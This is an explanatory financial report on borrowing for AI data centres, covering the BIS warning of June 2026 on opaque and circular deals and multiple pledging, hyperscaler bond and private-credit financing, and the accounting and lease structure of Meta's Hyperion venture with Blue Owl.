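# Opaque and leveraged AI infrastructure debt: the BIS warning of June 2026 and what it means for lenders

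## Why are AI data centres now built with borrowed money?

An AI data centre is a large building full of computer chips and the power, cooling and networking equipment that keeps them running. Companies use these centres to train AI models and run them for customers. For years, the big technology companies that built most data centres paid for them out of their own profits. In 2025 and 2026 they began to borrow on a large scale, as did some smaller companies that build for them or compete with them.

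The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) drew attention to this borrowing in its Annual Economic Report of 28 June 2026, which reviews the past year in the world economy, identifies risks and advises central banks and governments on policy. Central banks own the BIS and use it to coordinate their work. It does not supervise lenders, although Lichtenberg (2026) called it a watchdog in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. The opening chapter of the BIS report, *Progress and peril* (2026), lists the sustainability of AI investment among four pressure points, alongside inflation, financial vulnerabilities and weakening public finances. In the same chapter, the BIS warns that AI deals are poorly disclosed and that the same asset might secure more than one loan.

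Other central banks have since written about AI financing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Puga (2026) wrote *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* for the European Central Bank the same month.

### Who builds, who rents and who lends

Most of the money passes through the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, mainly Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most advanced models and rent much of their computing power. Like hyperscalers, neoclouds such as CoreWeave rent out computing power, but they are younger and usually borrow heavily to buy their chips. The chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), come from chip makers, above all Nvidia.

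A developer finds a site, constructs the building and leases it to a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The developer hires engineering and construction contractors. The BIS considers their balance sheets comparatively weak, so a cut in hyperscalers' spending would hurt them quickly. A chip maker or hyperscaler may also own shares in an AI lab or neocloud that is its customer. This is called circular financing because part of the invested money can come back to the investor as revenue.

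The lenders are banks, private credit funds, and bond buyers such as insurers and pension funds. Private credit means loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to a borrower. The fund and the borrower negotiate the terms privately, and the fund usually keeps the loan until the borrower repays it, so no public market sets a daily price for it.

Lenders care about collateral, the property they can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. Their legal claim on that property is called a lien. They also care about leverage, the share of an asset bought with borrowed money. If an owner puts $2 billion into a $10 billion data centre and borrows the other $8 billion, a 10% fall in the site's value halves the owner's stake but leaves the debt unchanged.

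### From bare land to running chips

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from the consultancy McKinsey that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre, and the servers and other equipment inside it for three quarters. One site can have several kinds of loan because the building and the equipment have to be paid for at different times and give lenders different collateral.

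Developers start by acquiring land and arranging a power supply. At this stage the project earns no rent, often has no tenant, and may have no firm date for a grid connection. A lender who foreclosed would get undeveloped land and a place in the connection queue. Developers therefore tend to fund this stage with their own and their shareholders' money, or with expensive short-term loans.

Construction needs far more money, and a construction loan normally pays out in instalments as the work advances. The borrower has no rent yet from which to repay the loan, and expects to replace it with a longer one once the building is finished. Lenders usually agree because a tenant has signed a lease. The US Federal Reserve found in its November 2026 stability report that developers use their tenants' leases to finance construction, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the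 AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Even with a lease, the building may open late or its power supply may be delayed. Aldasoro and colleagues give these risks, together with dependence on a single tenant, as reasons why ordinary bank loans and bonds may not suit such projects. A private credit fund can write loan conditions to fit one site, and can renegotiate them more easily than thousands of bondholders could.

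The chips are the largest item. They can be resold, unlike a half-finished hall, but newer models push their value down within a few years, so a loan against them has to be repaid quickly. Hyperscalers mostly buy their chips with general company funds, while neoclouds borrow against the chips and customers' rental contracts. GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs used as collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the same Federal Reserve report. In many leases the tenant installs its own chips, so the building and its contents have different owners and possibly different lenders.

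Once the site is open and tenants are paying rent on time, most of the early risks are over. The owner can then repay the construction loan by selling long-term bonds, or by pooling the rents from several sites and selling claims on the pool, which is a form of structured credit.

Aldasoro and colleagues note that borrowing lets a company spread the cost over time and match the length of its loans to the long economic life of data centre assets. This common argument for debt holds for the hall, the land and the grid connection, but much less well for the chips that make up much of the other three quarters of the cost.

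### From cash to debt

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capex. A company with comfortably positive free cash flow can build without raising outside money. The hyperscalers were in that position for a long time, and they carried substantially less debt relative to their assets than other American companies did.

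By June 2026 the five largest hyperscalers' commitments to AI-related capex were rising faster than their earnings and free cash flow, according to the BIS, which reported that they were set to spend over $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 together. In July FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put the cash capex of five hyperscalers above $690 billion for their 2026 financial years alone, an increase of more than 80%. That implies roughly $380 billion the year before and a two-year total of a little under $1.1 trillion, which is consistent with the BIS figure. Companies' own guidance for calendar 2026 came to nearly $800 billion on a wider definition that includes some leases and customer prepayments. Part of the increase reflects higher component prices, especially for memory chips. PIMCO, a large bond investor, cites a consensus forecast of $870 billion for 2027.

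The BIS suggests that companies are spending faster than their cash comes in because they expect a few players with superior technology to end up with most of the market. A company that waits until it can pay from profits may find the market already taken. Each company's choice makes sense on its own, but together they may build more than customers will pay for. Shortages of electricity and advanced chips add to the pressure, because companies sign long contracts early to secure capacity.

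Alphabet began borrowing heavily before it needed to, but by the second quarter of 2026 it had less choice. Its long-term debt more than quadrupled during 2025, from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, but it ended the year with $126.8 billion of cash, more than enough to repay it all. Investors were then willing to lend to technology companies for 30 or 40 years, and in some cases for 100, which gave a company with a lot to build good reason to borrow while it could. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in almost $40 billion and it spent $45 billion on equipment, so its free cash flow turned negative for the first time, according to 中财网's *AI热潮下科技巨头狂借债近2000亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. It stopped buying back shares, and in the first half of the year it sold $51.8 billion of bonds and nearly $50 billion of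 new shares.

FactSet had expected free cash flow for the 2026 financial year to fall close to zero or below at every hyperscaler except Alphabet and Microsoft. Alphabet's place among the exceptions now looks doubtful after a negative quarter, though one quarter does not determine the full-year result. Its share sale was also a surprise, raising almost as much as its bonds did. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had thought new equity a poor source of funds for these companies because share prices were volatile and new stock dilutes existing owners.

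Oracle started from a weaker position. Its long-term debt grew from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, against $31.3 billion of cash. S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. These figures come from 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026).

The bond market has supplied most of the hyperscalers' outside money. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short study from March, and most of those bonds run for more than five years. For 2026 the published totals differ widely, mainly because they count different borrowers:

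- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold about $194 billion of bonds by early August, nearly twice their total for all of 2025, by the count in 中财网.
- Adding related companies such as Nvidia, S&P Global counted $225 billion by late July, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Hyperscalers and data-centre developers together had sold almost $368 billion by late October, more than six times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). They accounted for about a third of that year's growth in bond sales worldwide.
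- For the five hyperscalers alone, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion in late November.

The Federal Reserve has the broadest measure. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg adds that such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve included public deals and one common type of private security, which large institutions can trade among themselves, but left out another type that borrowers place directly with a few investors. Many private data-centre loans would fall outside the count.

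Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related debt by July and attributed about 40% of it directly to the hyperscalers, according to 中财网. That is about $196 billion, very close to the narrower count for four of them a couple of weeks later. Other borrowers therefore took on most of the new AI debt.

### The size of the boom and the growth of private credit

The building boom was large relative to the US economy in 2025, but not unusually so. Aldasoro and colleagues found that spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of US GDP by mid-2025. Adding all other computer equipment and software brings the figure to 5%, above the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. Data centres and chip factories had added an average of 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth over three years, though the true contribution may be smaller because some of the equipment is imported. Investment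 rose relative to GDP by about as much as in the US shale boom of the mid-2010s and half as much as in the dot-com boom. The rise during the Japanese property boom of the 1980s was more than five times that of the AI boom.

The January forecasts behind the paper's comparisons had yearly US data-centre spending rising by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. On FactSet's figures, the capex of five hyperscalers rose by about $310 billion in one year. The two measures differ, since hyperscalers also build abroad and spend on more than data centres, but the gap is wide enough to make the forecasts look low.

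The same caution applies to the paper's estimates for private credit. Private credit funds of all kinds managed around $100 billion in 2010 and over $2.2 trillion by January 2026. Their outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, or nearly 8% of their lending. Aldasoro and colleagues extended the investment forecasts above to project that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

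Loans to AI companies were larger than other loans but had similar terms. They averaged $169 million, against $90 million for other borrowers. The average AI loan ran for 4.7 years at 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, compared with 4.8 years at 6.1 points for other loans. Just under half of the loans in each group had collateral. Lenders were therefore charging AI companies as if they were average risks, while share prices implied exceptional growth. According to the paper, either lenders were underestimating the danger or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

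That conclusion applies less clearly to data centres. The paper counts companies as AI companies if a commercial database lists them under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. Many of these are probably software companies that own no data centres, and a typical loan of $169 million is tiny beside a site that costs billions. The figures show that private credit has moved heavily into the AI sector, but they provide much less evidence about the terms on which it finances buildings and chips.

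### A claim on the company or a claim on the site

A hyperscaler can borrow for a $10 billion data centre in two ways, which give the lender very different claims.

It can sell $10 billion of its own bonds. This is corporate debt, which the whole company must repay. If the data centre turns out to be useless, the bondholders still receive their interest from advertising, cloud services or whatever else the company earns. But they normally have no lien on the site, only a general claim on the company alongside its other unsecured creditors.

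The other way is project debt. The partners set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company created only to own one site and borrow against it. Investors might put in $2 billion and lenders $8 billion. The SPV builds the data centre, leases it to the hyperscaler and repays the lenders out of the rent. The lenders hold a lien on the property and usually on the lease payments. If the rent stops, they can take over the site and look for another tenant, but without a guarantee they cannot pursue the hyperscaler for more than it owes under the lease. So project lenders have to study how long the lease lasts, how the tenant can leave it, and what a specialised building in that location would be worth to someone else, whereas buyers of corporate bonds study the company's total earnings.

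In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $30 billion deal for Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, a prominent example of a partnership with a private lender. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that a package of that size would have been unprecedented five years earlier. In the common form of these deals, which the BIS described in March, the hyperscaler takes a minority stake in the vehicle, signs a long lease or promises to buy its capacity, and may add guarantees. Private credit funds and other institutions hold the debt.

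Guarantees make the two kinds of debt harder to tell apart. If a highly rated tenant promises to cover most of what the lenders could lose, their loan is close to a claim on the tenant, even though the borrower is a small separate company. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of guarantees, purchase contracts and leases that have not yet begun at seven large technology companies, and none of this amount is recorded as debt. If there is no guarantee and the tenant can leave the lease early, repayment of the same loan depends on the resale value of one building.

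Both kinds of borrowing are already large. Partway through 2026, PIMCO counted about $136 billion of new bonds from hyperscalers themselves and another $58 billion tied to data centres. Private data-centre deals since the start of 2025 had reached nearly $200 billion by July, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by 中财网. Hyperscalers can choose between the two kinds based on price and convenience. Most developers and neoclouds have no large profitable business to borrow against, so their lenders depend on the tenant's rent and on what the site or the chips would sell for.

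## What exactly did the BIS say in June 2026?

The BIS's warning about poor disclosure and repeated pledging is a six-sentence paragraph on page 19 of a 26-page chapter. The chapter is mostly about tariffs, an oil shock, inflation and government debt. The paragraph supports a longer argument about how an AI slump could spread to the rest of the economy.

### The argument before the warning

The chapter begins with how the world economy withstood steep American tariffs in 2025, partly because AI spending raised US investment and Asian exports. War with Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz in early March 2026, cutting the supply of crude oil by more than 10 million barrels a day. The BIS says growth had depended on easy borrowing, falling interest rates and the AI boom, all of which were now under strain. It discusses four pressure points, starting with inflation and then AI investment. Inflation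 also matters to AI lenders because the BIS thinks higher interest rates, like disappointment about AI, could trigger a fall in asset prices.

The BIS accepts that AI is useful. It cites studies in which AI saved workers 20% to 50% of their time on single tasks, although estimates of the productivity gain for whole economies are below one percentage point a year. It worries that companies racing for market share may build too much, which can produce a loss for the whole sector in the adverse scenarios of its model. Lenders could then pull back suddenly, and the boom could become a "protracted investment bust".

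The BIS compares the AI boom with earlier booms in American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. In each case, a real technical advance attracted more money than it could earn back, and a recession followed. The BIS plots investment in each boom as a multiple of its level just before the boom. For AI it uses the hyperscalers' capital expenditure since 2023, but for the 1920s it uses all private fixed investment in the United States. A few companies can multiply their spending far more easily than a whole country can, so the graph is better evidence of how fast AI spending has grown than of how much the economy depends on it.

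In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had measured investment booms as a share of GDP, and the AI boom looked modest by comparison. They also found that a boom's size was a poor predictor of the damage afterwards. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier booms ended, and it slowed most after the dot-com boom, which had been small relative to GDP.

The BIS then explains how an AI bust could spread through the financial system. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, so a crash would probably reduce their spending more than it would have then. Investors abroad would lose money too, because US shares make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, a benchmark for world stock markets. Companies' debts would look riskier because lower valuations would narrow the gap between what they own and what they owe. Suppliers would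 be affected more directly, since a cut in hyperscalers' spending would take away the revenue they use to pay their lenders.

### The paragraph on opacity

The BIS also says that outsiders cannot see these deals clearly. It describes a web of private arrangements between hyperscalers, chip makers and AI labs. The most prominent is circular financing, in which an AI lab or neocloud commits to several years of purchases from its own investor. A lender may see a large order on a supplier's books without knowing how much of the customer's money came from the supplier.

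The BIS also says that data centre leases are long but contain exit clauses. A lender relying on a 20-year lease that the tenant can leave after five years may be sure of only five years of rent, plus any exit fee. The BIS does not say how early tenants can typically leave or how much they must pay to do so.

It then describes the terms of "such deals" as "typically poorly disclosed", and adds that there are "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". That last half-sentence is all the chapter contains on multiple pledging, and it has no footnote. It leaves three things unclear:

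- **Which deals.** The sentence directly follows the one about leased data centres, so it most naturally refers to them, but "such deals" could include circular financing too.
- **Which asset.** A borrower could pledge a building, its chips, the rent or the shares of the company that owns them.
- **What the lenders know.** Two lenders can openly share an asset, with a contract that says who gets paid first. This is ordinary practice. The danger is much greater if each lender believes that it has the only claim.

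The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) linked the pledging risk to chip makers that invest in AI labs, which then buy their chips. That is a possible reading of the BIS text but not the only one.

On the following page, the BIS reports that software companies often borrow from several private credit funds at once. A company can do this without pledging the same collateral twice, since the funds may share one lien or have none, so the practice is not evidence of multiple pledging.

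### What the three graphs measure

Graph 13.A, one of three graphs that accompany the discussion of AI debt, shows the yearly change in long-term debt, after repayments, at seven hyperscalers and 43 infrastructure providers. The providers include neoclouds and companies that work in power, construction, networking and cooling. The BIS took the figures from the companies' financial statements, so the graph omits any off-balance-sheet debt and probably understates the total. This is a serious gap in a discussion of opaque borrowing. The BIS also mentions debt issued by AI labs, but the graph doesn't include them.

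Graph 13.B concerns credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. The yearly price of this insurance, the CDS spread, rises when investors think default has become more likely. The BIS averaged the change in five-year spreads since January 2025 for 14 companies rated BBB or better, and compared it with an index of North American companies rated BBB. The 14 include five US hyperscalers, as well as chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

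The graph's scale runs only 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) in either direction. On $10 million of debt, a rise of 10 basis points adds $10,000 a year to the cost of insurance. The BIS says spreads have begun to widen "somewhat", which is a fair description. Every company counts equally in the average, so if one company's spread rose by 140 basis points and the other 13 stayed the same, the average would rise by only 10. The average could therefore hide trouble at a weaker borrower. The sample also excludes neoclouds and AI labs, which have less income from other businesses to fall back on.

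Graph 13.C shows the total multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026, both as spending by AI labs and as revenue for hyperscalers and chip makers. It separates circular deals from arm's-length deals, in which the supplier has not invested in its customer. The BIS compiled the totals from company announcements, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and reporting and estimates from Bloomberg, CNBC and *The Wall Street Journal*.

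These sources show what companies have said they will buy. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will pay, since a commitment may depend on unpublished conditions. The BIS also cites this graph to support its statement that the arrangements in the paragraph "together" provide a sizeable share of the sector's financing and future revenue. But the graph divides commitments only into circular and non-circular ones. It has no separate figure for leased data centres and no data on how often borrowers pledge the same asset twice.

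### What the BIS left out

The BIS names no company in its paragraph on opacity and cites no case of multiple pledging. The chapter also gives no probability for an AI bust and no estimate of what lenders would lose in one. Its model of an AI disappointment calculates the surplus or deficit of the whole AI sector, not lenders' losses.

The lack of a known case of double pledging is only weak evidence that none exists. The BIS does not supervise lenders, and for the deals in Graph 13.C it had to rely largely on public documents and the press. It calls for better data on private credit because authorities "cannot respond to risks they cannot see". Double pledging could go unnoticed because disclosure is poor, but that does not show that it has happened.

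### The comparison with 2008

The BIS observed that share prices and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply together, and cited the financial crisis of 2008 and the "dash for cash" of March 2020 as two times when they did. It said that a new repricing of risk "has the potential to be similarly disruptive". This comparison is looser than the one in The Next Web's headline, that an AI bust could hit credit markets "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis".

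The second example, March 2020, greatly widens the range of outcomes the warning covers. At the start of the pandemic, investors sold even safe assets to raise cash. The panic was severe, but central banks stepped in and markets recovered within months. The 2008 crisis was worse, bringing down major banks and leaving lenders with years of losses. The Next Web mentioned only 2008.

The BIS also gave two possible causes, higher interest rates or an AI bust, but the headline mentioned only AI. In either case, the BIS feared that lending to companies would freeze, which would cut investment across the economy. It thought the trouble could reach banks through their loans to private credit funds, but it did not forecast a banking collapse.

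Other headlines varied in how much weight they gave to AI. *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* (Crosman, 2026) named only AI. *Debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks* (The Business Times, 2026) listed it second, after public debt, which is closer to the weight the chapter gives it. Lichtenberg's headline described the boom as "headed for a reckoning", although the article noted that the BIS had stopped short of calling it a bubble.

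*Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the BIS's press release for the report, was milder than most of this coverage. It describes AI financing as "increasingly leveraged" and mentions complex links within the supply chain, but it does not mention multiple pledging or 2008.

### How the BIS's tone changed

The BIS published two studies of AI financing earlier in 2026, both by named staff members. Each has a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. The June chapter has no named authors, and its notice mentions only the member central banks. The June warning is therefore the BIS's own position, unlike the earlier studies.

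In January, Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate", partly because loans to AI companies made up only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. But their paper already mentioned circular financing and warned that some deals might hide leverage by moving it off the balance sheet. It also cited press commentary about investors who doubted the long-term value of data centres as collateral. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* emphasised these reservations and said that Aldasoro and colleagues saw more risk than people had previously thought. That was a selective reading, because the paper's summary described the risks as "moderate".

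*Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), the overview of the BIS's March Quarterly Review, described credit markets as "fairly stable". Concern about AI spending had mainly hurt technology shares, while fear that AI would displace software companies had hurt the private credit funds that lend to them. Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov were more worried in a separate box, the BIS staff study of the vehicles that hyperscalers set up with private lenders. They called this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like a company's own debt but mostly stay out of its accounts. They thought trouble could spread if a vehicle could not refinance its loans, if private lenders lost their appetite for risk, or if a hyperscaler had to honour a guarantee.

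Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) accurately attributed the study to BIS "officials", but readers could take this to mean that the BIS had already adopted the study's conclusions.

By June the BIS had taken up much of the staff's concern about opaque and circular deals. It also added a concern about multiple pledging, in which more than one lender has a claim on the same collateral. Neither earlier study mentions this, and the doubts about collateral in January were about what a data centre would be worth. The BIS did not explain why it added the point.

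Since January, companies had also borrowed much more for AI, and investors had come to expect several major central banks to raise interest rates, after earlier expecting cuts or no change. Some of the darker tone probably came from these changes rather than from new information about data-centre loans.

### What BIS officials added

Pablo Hernández de Cos, the general manager of the BIS, presented the report to the bank's annual meeting on 28 June. His speech, *Strengthening foundations for the future* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), warned of "opaque and circular financing structures" in some AI activities but did not mention multiple pledging. He advised his audience to balance optimism with caution.

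Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, went further in an interview with the *South China Morning Post*. He said that a correction could be "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because the parts of the financial system are so closely connected (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). Chapter I makes no such comparison. Wu also lists hedge funds among the channels for AI money, whereas the chapter links private credit to AI and discusses hedge funds in connection with government bonds and short-term funding markets. Zhang's remark is an official's judgement, and the article gives no data to support it.

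Hernández de Cos (2026) returned to the subject at a conference in Mumbai in September, in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*. He said that circular deals connect companies in ways that are hard to observe and sometimes hard to value, and he repeated the comparison with canals, railways and the dot-com boom. But he stated a qualification that the June chapter had only implied: "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead." He again did not mention multiple pledging.

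## How does data-centre debt stay off a technology company's balance sheet?

A company must report a debt on its balance sheet if it owes the money itself or controls the company that does. In many data-centre deals the hyperscaler does neither, because a separate company borrows the money and the hyperscaler is only its tenant and minority shareholder. The hyperscaler has promised to pay rent, but the rent does not count as a liability until the hyperscaler can use the building. Accountants call such obligations off-balance-sheet, although notes to the accounts may describe them in detail.

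### From joint venture to rent

BIS staff described the common structure in March 2026. Outside investors supply most of the equity for a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows the rest of the money it needs privately, builds the data centre and repays its lenders from the hyperscaler's rent. The hyperscaler may pay for its own minority stake with land or a half-finished building, and may manage the construction. In some deals, the borrower is instead a holding company that owns part of the vehicle.

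The hyperscaler replaces one very large upfront payment with an operating cost spread over many years, which lowers its capex and reported debt but raises its future rent.

Banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles. Projects usually sell bonds only once the site is running, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, however, sold bonds while the site was still under construction.

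### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the Hyperion venture and Meta 20%. They agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. The money pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not servers. Press accounts often give larger totals. The $30 billion usually quoted for the deal does not appear in Meta's announcement, and Deutscher (2026), in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*, reported a much higher figure for the whole campus.

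Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. If that cash bought 80% of the venture, the whole venture was then worth about $8.75 billion and Meta's 20% about $1.75 billion. Meta had apparently put in more than that, because the venture made it a one-time payment. Meta announced the payment as about $3 billion, but the cash-flow statement in its annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools, lists $2.55 billion.

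Blue Owl's side borrowed through Beignet Investor, the holding company that owns its stake in the venture. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital-markets magazine. PIMCO was the main buyer. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), and so mature in 2049. S&P Global Ratings rated them A+, which it discussed in a webinar, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That is one notch below S&P's equivalent of Meta's Aa3 rating from Moody's.

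Meta did not issue these bonds, so they do not appear in its accounts. The $27 billion in its filings is the development cost, which is easy to mistake for the debt because the two figures are so close. Blue Owl's 80% share of that cost is only $21.6 billion, $5.7 billion less than Beignet borrowed. Interest probably accounts for much of the gap, because the venture will collect no rent for more than three years.

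In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) put its initial rent commitment at about $12.31 billion for four years starting in 2029, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. It can then renew for a total of up to 20 years. Even if all the rent from the first four years went to the bondholders, it would repay less than half of what they lent, so they need Meta to keep renewing or someone else to pay. If Meta uses all its options, the last lease will end in 2049, the year the bonds mature.

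### Why Meta can leave after four years

American data-centre leases traditionally ran for 10 to 15 years. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the rating agency Moody's attributes the newer, shorter terms to the life of the main computing equipment, which is four to six years. A tenant that renews its lease is therefore usually also committing to buy a new generation of hardware. In 2025, Meta could not know how much computing power it would want in 2033, or where.

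That freedom creates a risk for lenders. If Meta leaves in 2033, it can take its servers with it, and the venture will have an empty two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana that very few companies could fill. The rating agency KBRA warns that broader rights for tenants to end a lease, reduce their space or pass the lease to another company make a landlord's income harder to predict, especially at a site with one tenant.

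In June 2026, the BIS described long leases with exit clauses. Hyperion has short leases with renewal options. The two arrangements differ legally but leave lenders in much the same position, because neither guarantees rent after the date when the tenant may leave.

Clifford Chance lists other ways a lease can fail to deliver the expected rent. The tenant may pay less if the landlord misses its service targets, or gain a right to leave if the grid cannot supply enough power. The tenant may also transfer the lease to a company with weaker credit. The firm advises developers to limit these risks before signing. It also says that a right to leave when the landlord is not at fault is a "non-starter" for a good rating, and that any exit should carry a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. Rating agencies give little or no value to renewals the tenant can refuse.

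By those standards, Hyperion's four-year lease is far too short for its debt. Yet Clifford Chance, which worked on the deal, puts it in the strongest of three groups, where the bond's rating follows the tenant's. The firm says leases in this group run until the bonds mature, but Hyperion's will do so only if Meta renews it every time. The deal's strength comes from a separate promise Meta made about the value of the buildings.

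### How the residual value guarantee works

A residual value guarantee is a tenant's promise to make up some or all of the shortfall if the property is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. At Hyperion the agreed sum, or threshold, begins at about $28 billion and falls over time. Meta has not published the yearly figures. Suppose that it leaves in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $25 billion:

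- If the campus is worth $25 billion or more, Meta owes nothing.
- If it is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $10 billion.
- If it is worth nothing, Meta pays the full $25 billion.

The opening threshold is slightly larger than the $27.3 billion of bonds, which suggests that the parties set it to cover the lenders, with little left over for the owners' equity. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders.

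Meta says it has promised to pay the difference between the threshold and the campus's fair value, and only if "certain other conditions are met". It does not say what those conditions are. Wallstreetcn's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* (2025), a summary of criticism in *The Wall Street Journal*, overstates the promise by saying Meta would cover everything owed to bondholders if it left and no new tenant came.

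The fair value of a building with few possible buyers can also be hard to establish. In the example above, if a valuer put the campus at $20 billion, Meta would owe $5 billion. If the venture could then sell it for only $15 billion, the lenders and owners would be $5 billion short, unless the contract ties the payment to an actual sale.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, but the leases could last for 20. This gap may not matter much, because if Meta renews for the last time in 2045, it will owe four more years of rent. Lenders are safe if that rent can repay the debt remaining at that point. The falling threshold is a sign that lenders expect the debt to shrink over the years.

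Meta takes back much of the risk that the short lease removed. If AI demand holds up and other companies want the campus, Meta can leave at little or no cost. But if demand collapses, the campus will probably be at its lowest value when Meta most wants to leave. Meta would then have to either keep renting space it does not need, for about $3 billion a year if the rent stays level, or pay a shortfall that could be several times that amount.

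### Who controls the venture?

Accountants treat a vehicle like Hyperion's as a variable interest entity, a company in which voting rights do not settle who is in control. deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, a joint article by two financial newsletters, set out the test. A company must consolidate the vehicle, which means adding its assets and debts to its own, if it meets two conditions:

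- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic results.
- It could bear losses, or receive benefits, large enough to matter to the vehicle.

Meta's guarantee alone could cost it billions, but Meta argues in its accounts that it should not consolidate the venture because it lacks the power to make the decisions with the greatest effect. It says these are decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings. Blue Owl's side controls the venture's board.

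Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal* found this implausible. Meta is managing the construction, will manage and occupy the whole property, and knows far more about running data centres than a financial firm does. According to Wallstreetcn, Meta also bears the risk of delays and cost overruns.

The disagreement is about how long Meta is likely to stay. If it stays for 20 years, the venture's results will depend mainly on how well Meta built the campus and on its decisions to renew. If it leaves after four, Blue Owl's decisions about what to do with the empty campus will matter most. Meta's accounting therefore gives a lot of weight to an early departure, which Meta may consider unlikely. The rules allow this to some extent, because they require companies to consider what the vehicle was designed for and what risks it was meant to pass on, which clearly include the risk of an empty building.

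Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment without qualification in the 2025 accounts, but listed the decision as a critical audit matter. Auditors must report such matters whenever a material item involves especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement. The *Journal* called the listing a red flag, and IFR described the decision as a borderline call. Two newsletters, deepquarry and McKenna, disagreed with that reading. Their argument is stronger, because nothing in the standard connects critical audit matters with doubtful accounting. EY's statement shows that the decision was difficult, but doesn't show how close EY came to rejecting it. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already said in December 2025 that AI data centres raised questions of this kind, without naming Meta.

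The effect of consolidation on Meta's reported debt is less certain. deepquarry and McKenna expect it to add billions. But Beignet, which owes the bonds, is an owner of the venture and not part of it, so the amount would depend on how accountants treated Beignet as well as the venture. IFR overlooks this distinction when it applies Meta's statement about the venture to Beignet.

### Why future rent appears only in the notes

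Even if Meta does not consolidate the venture, it must still record its own lease. Under American accounting rules, however, a tenant records a lease liability only when the owner makes the property available for use. Until then, the two sides have only exchanged promises. Companies treat orders for undelivered machines similarly.

Hyperion's leases begin in 2029, so for more than three years after the deal the $12.31 billion of rent appears only in the notes to Meta's accounts. Meta's other leases also stay off the balance sheet until they begin. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that had not begun. Six months later it had $355.7 billion, with start dates as late as 2036, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Its long-term debt on the balance sheet was $80.9 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because the lease total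 adds up decades of rent without discounting later payments, but no plausible discount rate would close it.

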